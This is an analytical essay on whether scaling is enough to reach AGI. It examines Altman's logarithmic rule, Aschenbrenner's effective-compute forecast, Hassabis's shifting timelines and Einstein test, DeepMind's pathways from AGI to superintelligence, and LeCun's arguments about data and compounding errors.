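Sutskever guessed that another hundredfold increase in scale would help without transforming everything, but he gave no way to check this. Sam Altman and Leopold Aschenbrenner have tried to measure what such an increase brings. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources behind it. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added up tenfold increases in "I. From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

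### "The Intelligence Age"

According to Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文*, Altman summed up the rise of AI in 15 words in September 2024, writing that deep learning worked, "got predictably better with scale", and received more and more resources. He added that people had discovered an algorithm that could learn "any distribution of data", or the rules that produce it.

Taken literally, that covers every subject. But an algorithm that can learn anything in principle may need more data or compute than anyone has, which was Branwen's early worry about text prediction. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes Altman as writing, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." He left open whether more scale or new ideas would solve them. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might arrive "in a few thousand days". Three thousand days would end in December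 2032, though The Decoder notes that he allowed for longer.

### The log rule

Altman (2025) stated his rule in *Three Observations*, a blog post from February of that year. A model's intelligence, he wrote, "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". As a formula:

I = k × log₁₀(R) + c

where I is intelligence, R is resources, k is the gain from each tenfold increase, and c depends on where the scale starts. Altman gave no value for k or c.

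Suppose k is 10 points and a developer starts by spending $1 million. Raising the budget to $10 million adds 10 points for an extra $9 million. The fifth tenfold increase, from $10 billion to $100 billion, also adds 10 points but costs an extra $90 billion. Every further tenfold increase would add another 10 points. Altman wrote that it appears possible to spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains.

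He based this on the scaling laws. But on those curves, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, and the gains shrink much faster if the loss has a floor. The last column below starts from Chinchilla and uses the corrected constants.

| Tenfold increase | Gain under the log rule | Fall in loss, GPT-3 curve without a floor | Fall in loss, Chinchilla curve with a floor |
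|---|---|---|---|
| First | k | 0.18 | 0.053 |
| Second | k | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Third | k | 0.15 | 0.023 |
| Fourth | k | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Fifth | k | 0.12 | 0.010 |

In the last column, all future steps together can never add up to more than 0.16.

Altman's log rule and the power law can both be true if "intelligence" means the negative logarithm of the loss above the floor. If that loss is a × C^(−b), its negative logarithm is b × log(C) plus a constant, which has the form of Altman's rule. But then the rule only restates the scaling law and does not show what a model can do. If intelligence means a percentage on a test, the rule must eventually fail because scores cannot exceed 100%, and so must the straight line on OpenAI's chart for o1.

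Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has a better candidate for a unit, an index that combines many benchmarks. The top score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 of a tenfold increase. Altman's rule predicts steady gains from exponentially growing compute, and these figures imply a gain of about 20 points per tenfold increase.

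But models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, which at the same growth in compute is less than 9 per tenfold increase. So k depends on the kind of model. It more than doubled with reasoning models, although part of that gain comes from the extra compute they use when they answer. The index is also only one way of combining the benchmarks, and another could turn the straight line into a curve.

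In September 2025, Altman described a plan for a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At that rate, going from 1 gigawatt to 10 would take nine weeks, from 10 to 100 would take 90 weeks, and from 100 to 1,000 would take more than 17 years. Under the logarithmic rule, each of these expansions would yield the same gain in intelligence if the chips didn't improve.

### Compute for training and compute for answers

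Most earlier statements of the scaling hypothesis were about training. By adding "and run", Altman also counted inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. Under his rule, two copies of the same model can differ in intelligence if one uses more compute to answer.

This makes it harder to say what R is. Altman listed training compute, data and inference compute as the main resources but didn't say how much of one could substitute for another. *Situational Awareness* cites a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which using about 16 times as much compute during play had the same effect as using 10 times as much in training. In Ord's comparison for reasoning models, by contrast, increasing inference compute helped far more than the same increase in reinforcement learning compute. A usable version of the rule would need a separate k for each resource, and perhaps for each kind of task.

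A developer also pays for training only once, but pays for thinking every time the model answers. If a company serves a billion answers a day that cost it a cent each, letting the model think ten times longer raises the daily bill from $10 million to $100 million.

Extra thinking also helps only if the model can use it. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that models could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. He guessed that this increase of four orders of magnitude might be worth three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But a model that tried to reason for that long would get stuck or lose track of its reasoning. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might fix this, and OpenAI's o1 soon showed that this kind of training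 could work. Altman could include the resources used to run a model in his rule because researchers had found a way to make long reasoning useful.

### Why anyone would keep paying

Altman's other two observations explain why he expected the spending to continue. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example is a 150-fold drop in price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Aschenbrenner gives much smaller drops from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, 6-fold for input and 4-fold for output. Altman probably meant GPT-4o mini, a smaller model OpenAI released in July 2024.

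Such savings come partly from better algorithms, which aren't on his list of resources. If the same budget buys ten times as much each year, a company can gain intelligence without spending more. The log rule therefore describes a developer's options at one moment, and as methods improve, developers get more intelligence at every level of resources.

Altman's third observation is that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". The case for investment depends on this, because if each step costs ten times as much as the last but is worth only five times as much, the spending soon stops making sense. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future, but he offered no measurement of the value.

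### What Altman has claimed about AGI

A month before *Three Observations*, Altman wrote in the post "Reflections" that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He was claiming that the known methods are enough, which is different from claiming that scale is enough. In the same post, he described reasoning models as a new paradigm and said OpenAI would have to build things it could "barely imagine now".

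Altman did not mean that OpenAI had already reached AGI. Two weeks later, when rumors spread that it had, he told fans to lower their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025).

In "Reflections", Altman also forecast that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. That is a little strict, since Altman only said it "may" happen, but the wording shows how early he thought the change could come. His forecast in the June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" has done better. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights, and the mathematical proofs of that autumn clearly qualify.

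Altman explains most clearly in the June essay how he divides the credit between ideas and scale. He wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", because the scientific insights behind GPT-4 and o3 were hard-won but would take the field very far. Sutskever said something similar while at OpenAI, but added that AGI would probably take another form. Altman didn't add this, though he did expect AI to help discover better algorithms, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

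In September 2025, Altman gave similar credit to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleague Szymon Sidor. When most researchers believed that reinforcement learning didn't scale, the two scaled it up anyway to see where it would break, which led to OpenAI's Dota system. Altman also credited them with early ideas behind the reasoning models and with progress on "new paradigms". The Dota story supports the case for scaling, but the rest of his praise is for their research.

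In October 2026, VandeHei summarized Kevin Roose's view that Altman has an "unshakable belief in limitless scaling". "Limitless" fairly describes the log rule, but Altman's posts don't support the stronger reading that he thinks scale made the inventions unnecessary.

Altman's definition of AGI is too loose to settle whether anyone has reached it. In *Three Observations*, he called AGI a weakly defined term and described it as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. He didn't say how many fields or propose a test. In a footnote, he said he didn't mean to change the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, so the term also had contractual uses for OpenAI.

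### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, which he called OOMs. Adding OOMs multiplies the underlying factors, so a 1,000-fold gain (3 OOMs) and a 100-fold gain (2 OOMs) combine to make a 100,000-fold gain (5 OOMs).

Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude (OOMs) of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, and called the total "effective compute". Algorithmic efficiency covers what Amodei calls compute multipliers, so a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute counts as one OOM.

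| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

His third category is "unhobbling", removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. He included training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools, longer prompts, and software that has several copies of a model plan and criticize a piece of work. He left unhobbling out of his total because he found it hard to convert into compute, although people sometimes describe the total as the sum of all three categories. He did write that step-by-step reasoning could be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute on mathematics, and that better training and tools raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40% without a new base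 model.

Aschenbrenner related OOMs to ability by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that if 4.5 to 6 OOMs produced that change, about 5 more should produce another of similar size, and that unhobbling would turn the resulting chatbot into something like a remote coworker. By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

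At the low end of Aschenbrenner's forecast, effective compute grows by a factor of 1,000, whereas the previous jump required a factor of at least 30,000. The forecast therefore implies a second jump of the same size only in the upper part of its range.

The school comparison is the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's argument. He extrapolated from a single past jump and admitted that the comparison was highly imperfect. Like Altman's "intelligence", it has no unit, so nobody knows how many orders of magnitude separate a high-school student from a research engineer, or whether the two lie on the same trend line.

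He also acknowledged that training data could run short. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the web contained only about 30 trillion once duplicates were removed. Under Hoffmann's rule, a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the tokens, or 150 trillion. Aschenbrenner wrote that without something new, progress would level off despite the investment. He expected companies to get around this "data wall" with synthetic data or reinforcement learning, but he saw "a very real chance" that they wouldn't.

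### Whether new algorithms count as scale

Aschenbrenner wrote that his forecast requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph". One of those lines tracks improvements in algorithms, which people have to invent. These improvements account for about 2 of the 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in his best guess. He suggested that algorithmic progress might account for most of the gains once unhobbling is included.

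Effective compute also makes scaling look more regular than it is. For example, a new design that lowers GPT-3's loss by 5% counts as an extra 0.46 OOM of effective compute, which puts the new model exactly on the old curve. Any other invention counted this way would also fall on the curve. Aschenbrenner cited a consistent trend over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute as evidence for scaling, but part of that consistency comes from how effective compute is defined.

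One of Aschenbrenner's own examples shows the role of new algorithms. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. The researchers wrote that simply making models bigger would be impractical and that the field would probably need "new algorithmic advancements". Within about a year the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. Aschenbrenner presented this as a defeat for the skeptics, and they were certainly wrong about how long it would take. But the gains came partly from the kind of advances the researchers had asked for, which arrived quickly. The model that reached 50% answered each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, and Aschenbrenner estimated that step-by-step reasoning was worth more than a tenfold increase in compute.

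Counting algorithms as scale changes the hypothesis. Branwen's strong version requires one scalable architecture and then growth, while Aschenbrenner's requires growth and a steady supply of new methods, including a solution to the shortage of data. If all research on methods had stopped with GPT-4, his own figures imply growth of 2 or 3 OOMs by the end of 2027, about half of the earlier jump.

Aschenbrenner's approach is reasonable for forecasting when AGI would arrive, because it doesn't matter for that purpose whether gains come from chips or better algorithms, as long as both keep coming. Algorithmic efficiency had improved by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade, so assuming that it would continue to improve was no more speculative than assuming that people would keep building data centers. But his forecast, like Amodei's, could come true without showing that scale is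 enough.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast has a year left to run, and physical compute is roughly where he expected. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Aschenbrenner's estimates for GPT-4 range from 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25, so Grok 4 used between 12 and 63 times as much, a gain of 1.1 to 1.8 OOMs. Reaching 2 OOMs would take at most eight times Grok 4's compute, or a little over a year's growth at the recent rate. Larger runs may already exist, since companies often keep these figures secret.

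Several of his other predictions have come true. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker article that credits him with foreseeing, among other things, that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defense budget and that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. A partly AI-written review, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, graded eight major predictions in mid-2026. It found three on track, two open, two too early to judge, and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open models would fade.

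Aschenbrenner's main forecast, of AI that can fully replace an AI researcher, hasn't come true yet. In Epoch's November tests, no model met the organization's standard for its own staff. But the trend favors Aschenbrenner more than his critics. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic.

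Aschenbrenner has since become more confident. He now runs a hedge fund, and in a letter to its investors dated 24 November 2026 he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026). The letter also disclosed that the fund had lost 65% in one quarter on AI stock bets made with borrowed money. The loss reflects on his risk management more than on his view of AI, but he does have a financial stake in the forecast, and Anthropic is the fund's largest private investment.

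Aschenbrenner's reasoning has shifted toward algorithms. According to 晓静's *爆仓的"AI股神"写了一封167页的长信* (2026), he estimates that algorithmic progress is now two to three times as fast as before, because AI does a growing share of the research, and that AI as a whole is advancing 1.5 to 2 times as fast. This is consistent with his earlier rates of half an OOM a year from compute and half from algorithms. Doubling or tripling the algorithmic rate raises the total from 1 OOM a year to between 1.5 and 2, with algorithms supplying two thirds to three quarters of it.

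He expects 2027 to bring two to six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. His supporting figures mostly measure activity. For instance, OpenAI's agents now put in about eight workdays for every human workday, up from 0.7 in May 2025. An agent's workday may produce much less than a person's, so the ratio doesn't show an eightfold gain in research. He doesn't expect physical growth to speed up until 2028, when AI would help design chips and robots would help build data centers.

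## Google DeepMind's leaders on scale and breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, is as keen on scaling as Altman is but less sure that it will be enough. In December 2025 he told Axios' Mike Allen that developers must push the scaling of current systems as far as it will go. He thought scaling would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, but he guessed that AGI would also need one or two breakthroughs.

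Hassabis's advice to scale doesn't depend on that guess. If AGI needs very large models, a company should build them whether or not AGI also needs something else. Because he has allowed for both outcomes, almost nothing could prove him wrong, and neither side of the debate over whether scale is enough can fairly claim his support.

Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind day to day. In August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that he would become Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees Google's Gemini models, and Hassabis advises him.

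### The missing abilities

In January 2026, Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He also wanted models to have better memory and to make more efficient use of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of the same interview, reports that his list also includes world models. A world model represents how surroundings change and respond to actions, so a system with one can test a plan internally before acting. World models would help with long-term planning, another weakness he has named, and robots need them most. Hassabis told Bloomberg that month that a breakthrough in physical intelligence was 18 months to two years away. According to Stellar Moments' summary, he said the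 algorithms had to become more robust with less data, because artificial data about the physical world is much harder to generate than digital data.

He puts original thought above all of these. At Davos, also in January, he discussed life after AGI with Amodei. According to Stellar Moments' *The Cautious Optimist* (2026), he argued that the path to AGI depends less on how soon AI can automate coding than on when it can form scientific hypotheses and theories. He had made the same point a year earlier, noting that a program can play Go like a world champion and asking whether one could have invented the game.

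This is a long list for someone who expects one or two breakthroughs. He can hold both views if one invention would supply several of the abilities, or if scale would supply most of them. Scale might well help with memory, since a developer can spend more compute on longer prompts. Branwen expected large models to develop continual learning too, if developers simply kept training them. The case for scale is weakest for inventing theories, because nobody has a curve showing how that ability grows with compute.

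Hassabis told Bloomberg that he disagreed with Sutskever that AI was returning to research, because "we never left the age of research". He also disagreed with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks models like today's are a dead end.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Hassabis turned his demand for original thought into a test. As 程 (2026) describes it in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an AI would receive only the scientific knowledge people had before 1901. It would then have to produce, without hints, what Albert Einstein published in 1905: special relativity, the explanation of the photoelectric effect (in which light knocks electrons out of metal), the account of Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid), and the equation E = mc².

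He chose relativity as his example because the facts Einstein needed were already available, but nobody had posed the problem. By 1900 physicists had equations that gave light a single speed, and experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the medium that supposedly carried it. Einstein resolved the conflict by giving up the accepted assumption that observers moving relative to each other agree on which events happen at the same time.

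The test would be awkward to run. Models need enormous amounts of text, and far less survives from before 1901 than exists on today's web, so a model might fail for lack of data rather than lack of originality. A single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer. A strict cutoff would also exclude evidence that Einstein had, since his paper on light drew on measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902. And an examiner who asks the AI to reconcile mechanics with the theory of light has already done part of the work by identifying the problem.

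Its one great advantage is that examiners know what a right answer looks like, so it avoids Amodei's main uncertainty, which is about tasks whose results nobody can check.

In a spring 2026 interview that Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". His test follows from this definition, because if a human mind produced relativity, AGI should be able to as well. Almost no human could pass this test, so it seems a strange standard for human-level intelligence. Sutskever once counted an average college student as an AGI, and by that standard Hassabis's test is far too hard.

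The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 don't meet Hassabis's standard either, because they settled problems that people had posed, and he wants systems that also invent their own conjectures.

### A forecast that moved both ways

In October 2026 Hassabis told Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) identifies the interview and quotes him as saying his forecasts keep moving closer to the present. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), which still calls him DeepMind's chief executive, also gives his forecasts from April and June. The dates of his forecasts are less orderly than the steady countdown described in press reports, from five to ten years, to three to five, to two to three.

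| When he spoke | Forecast | Implied date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | five to ten years | late 2030 to late 2035 |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by spring 2031 |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take one at most | mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| July 2026 | two to five years | mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
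| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

The December figure comes from Hassabis's conversation with Allen, as summarized in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. The July figure comes from a Semafor interview summarized in The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. His forecast lengthened during 2025 and then shortened again. The October window lies entirely inside the one he gave in early 2025, so over nearly two years his forecast has become more precise but not really earlier. It has changed a lot since December 2025, however.

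His first statement of this kind, in May 2023, was vaguer. He expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" (Fortune, 2023). That has come true, but he didn't say such systems would be AGI.

It isn't clear what shortened the forecast in 2026, though 澎湃新闻 gives progress at Isomorphic Labs as one reason. Better drug design is weak evidence for AGI because a system can be superhuman in one science and useless elsewhere. In April Hassabis had named compute as the biggest bottleneck. That is consistent with his waiting for new ideas if researchers need compute to find out which ideas work at scale, as Khatri's team did with reinforcement learning.

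He may still think that scale isn't enough, even though his forecast is now shorter. In the October interview he still said that AGI should differ from current models by thinking consistently and proposing original ideas. Breakthroughs are harder to schedule than data centers, but his forecast implies that any missing ones will arrive within three years.

Shane Legg, another co-founder and DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, distinguishes "minimal AGI" from full AGI. In December 2025 he gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade, according to StationLM's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). He saw current systems as superhuman in language and knowledge but fragile in reasoning, continual learning and visual understanding.

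### Scaling as one road out of four

Legg is also the last-named of fourteen authors on *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a long DeepMind report from June 2026 that they have since updated. The report is about what happens after AGI, which it defines as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. This is a much lower bar than the Einstein test, so a system could be AGI by the report's definition but not by Hassabis's.

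They use "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) to mean a system that should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

They describe four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could scale up compute, models and data. They could find a new paradigm, such as a completely different architecture. Many AGIs could organize themselves into groups that are collectively superintelligent, or AI could repeatedly improve its own successors. The four can happen in parallel and speed each other up. Only scaling has a long enough record to fit forecasts to past data.

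The report starts from AGI and doesn't set out a route to it. But Genewein and colleagues write in passing that there is "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach won't reach human-level AGI, even with fine-tuning, long reasoning and tools. The missing ingredients they name include continual learning, working memory and reliable decision-making. They cite no survey for this consensus, and some prominent figures disagree. Amodei thinks existing methods may be enough, and Altman has written that OpenAI knows how to build AGI.

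They expect developers to add most of these ingredients through "evolutions" of the current paradigm, which large teams are already working on, and reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes. Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs could fall into either category. For example, if continual learning needed only a better training procedure for transformers, he could call that a breakthrough even if they considered it an evolution.

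### Whether scaling would be enough after AGI

Genewein and colleagues start from Sutton's argument that if intelligence is largely search, through possible models or possible futures, then more compute allows more search and therefore more intelligence. But they point out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess. If a program has to find the right combination of 100 yes-or-no choices by checking every combination, each extra choice doubles the work, so a thousand times the compute lets it handle only 110 choices. Most of the progress comes from methods that avoid checking bad options, and people have had to invent those methods.

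But they also give an argument that scaling would be enough. Once a human-level AGI exists, a company could run millions or billions of copies, each much faster than a person. They find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy were any smarter. They therefore think the main question is whether scaling can continue for long enough.

They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three, for a combined factor of 11.25. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years, so for every copy of a model running today there could be ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

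In this argument, scale means running more copies of the same network, whereas in Branwen's hypothesis it means making the network larger, which gives it new abilities. A billion copies of a system that couldn't think of relativity might not think of it either. Whether the copies can combine into something cleverer depends on how they divide the work and share results, which is the subject of the pathway about groups. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this and call it an open question how much a group of identical models gains from working together.

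They are also undecided about how abilities grow with compute. Under Altman's logarithmic rule, exponential growth in compute brings only steady progress. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential too. They consider both outcomes possible, as well as anything in between.

### What could slow it down

The nearest obstacle is a shortage of data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Models can write more, but training each generation on the unfiltered output of the last can make performance level off or get worse. A better method is to let a model spend extra compute on each problem, then train the next model on its best answers. AlphaZero improved at Go in roughly this way. Simulations and reinforcement learning can also turn compute into data. The team concludes that a data shortage could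 slow scaling without stopping it, provided data generation grows about as fast as compute.

That depends on telling good answers from bad ones. In Go, the rules determine who won, but the team admits that nobody knows how to evaluate general intelligence above the human level quickly and reliably. They list this "evaluation problem" separately, mainly as a threat to self-improvement, but it also limits the supply of useful synthetic data.

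Money is harder to generate than data. If investment kept growing 2.5-fold a year for a decade, it would rise about 9,500-fold, and a company that now spends $10 billion a year would have to spend $95 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. So investment growth has to slow, unless AI makes the economy grow explosively. If investment stayed flat, the team's other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, and a thousandfold gain would take about four and a half years instead of three.

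Energy, chip supply and the environmental impact of data centers could also limit scaling. When models are spread over thousands of chips, moving data between the chips and their memory can take longer than the calculations, and each extra chip then adds less than the last. Governments might also slow development after an accident or a public backlash.

Another obstacle they list is that current models learn mostly from concepts people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. AI寒武纪, in *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, credits this "abstraction barrier" to Alexander Lerchner, one of the fourteen authors, and repeats his example that a modern model trained on science from before Isaac Newton would struggle to arrive at general relativity, even with as much data as models get today. If Lerchner is right, scaling up pretraining wouldn't get a system through Hassabis's similar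 Einstein test. The system might need to learn by experimenting, and then the speed of physical experiments would limit it. The report argues that large groups of AIs could still collectively surpass people.

DeepMind has since presented the same four pathways to a wider public in *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a November essay published through the DeepMind Institute. Google and DeepMind launched the institute in September to make academic research accessible, as Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. The essay has the same lead author, so it adds no independent support. An earlier essay from the institute, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), instead suggests that AGI itself may arrive as a society of agents rather than a single mind, so groups would matter before AGI as well as after it.

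### Whether the weak hypothesis still fits

In Branwen's weak hypothesis, DeepMind would invent the algorithms a brain uses one at a time and scale each. Hassabis now starts from a large pretrained model and expects to add one or two things to it. He also allows that nothing more may be needed, which the weak hypothesis ruled out. The inventions he still hopes for resemble the old program, since brains also have memory, plan and learn continually.

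He told Allen that he had been agnostic about methods in that earlier period. "If you're a true scientist, you can't get too dogmatic," he said. According to TeamDay's summary, DeepMind worked on language models, AlphaZero-style systems and neuroscience-inspired designs in parallel, and moved resources to scaling once it showed results. The language models it names, Chinchilla and Sparrow, date from 2022, so the summary must cover several years.

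This agrees with Branwen about how DeepMind spent its compute but not about why. A laboratory might run many projects whether it was convinced that AGI needs many modules or had no firm theory. Kevin Roose's book gives a less flattering account. VandeHei, summarizing it, writes that Hassabis was "deeply skeptical of the scaling laws" that gave OpenAI and Anthropic their early lead. This fits Mallaby's report that people at DeepMind disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. Hassabis may have been open to scaling in principle but still bet against it.

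Hassabis's present view is closer to the one Nando de Freitas gave in his 2022 thread about Gato. De Freitas described work on memory, data and learning from experience as a set of scaling challenges, while Hassabis describes much the same work as a search for breakthroughs.

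## LeCun and other founders who deny that scale suffices

Hassabis expects to add one or two things to today's models, but Yann LeCun thinks those models are the wrong place to start. LeCun, who developed the convolutional network in the late 1980s, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which is building an alternative.

The claim that scale isn't enough can mean that more compute has stopped helping, that pretraining a language model won't suffice, or that no known method will. LeCun accepts that compute helps. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that language models had surprised people by understanding more as they grew, and that they would keep improving. But he denies that pretraining is enough. LeCun (2023) wrote on Twitter that the models' weak reasoning and planning "will not be fixed by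 making them bigger and training them on more data." He also denies that any known method is enough. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2024) wrote that AI still needed "major advances" to match even animals.

### What text leaves out

LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of data used to train a language model with the amount a young child takes in through sight. A large language model of 2024 was trained on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the child's two million optic nerve fibers each carry about 10 bytes a second. The child has therefore received about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes, some 50 times as much as the model.

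This reverses the comparison that troubles Amodei and Sutskever, who count words and find that models need far more data than people. If LeCun is right to count sight, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is drawing on a lot of data from years of watching things move. That explains driving better than it explains mathematics, which people also learn quickly but can't pick up by watching.

Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text holds more than a byte of vision. This objection is serious because most of what a child sees in one moment is nearly identical to what the child saw the moment before. If only about 2% of it is new, vision's 50-fold advantage in bytes disappears. LeCun himself wants machines to discard most visual detail.

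LeCun's argument is stronger as a claim about the kind of information that text contains. He thinks most of what babies learn about objects and gravity never gets written down, because people don't write what everyone knows. Fridman answered that this knowledge gets into text indirectly, for example through jokes about dropped cups.

Experiments support both men. Learning to predict can give an AI an internal model of the world, but that model can be flawed even when the predictions are accurate. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a small GPT trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. Another model predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its internal map was full of nonsensical routes.

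### Errors that compound

LeCun's other argument concerns how language models write. They are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and treat each as part of the input for the next. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The same calculation gave janus's 100-step task a 37% chance of success with an error rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance for an answer of 1,000 tokens falls to about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. In posts that Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he granted that training can lower the error rate but said it can't remove the problem.

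The formula is correct if errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the rest as an empirical question.

Even on LeCun's assumptions, the formula gives some support to scaling, because small gains per step can bring large gains on whole tasks, as janus argued. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task a model can complete half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps, where e is the error rate per step. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

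Sinha's team then tested the assumptions. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the open models in the main test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Their errors also became more frequent as the task went on, so LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these models. When the team planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more of their own, and larger models had the same weakness.

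Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument, because reasoning models write far more tokens. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the answer for good, a model that reasoned for 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts.

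Part of the explanation may be that most tokens hardly matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If every token in a 100-token answer carries a 1% risk of error, the answer has a 37% chance of being correct. If only 9 of the tokens carry that risk, the chance rises to 91%. Accuracy still decays as answers get longer, only more slowly, unless the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they have not fitted their formula to a benchmark.

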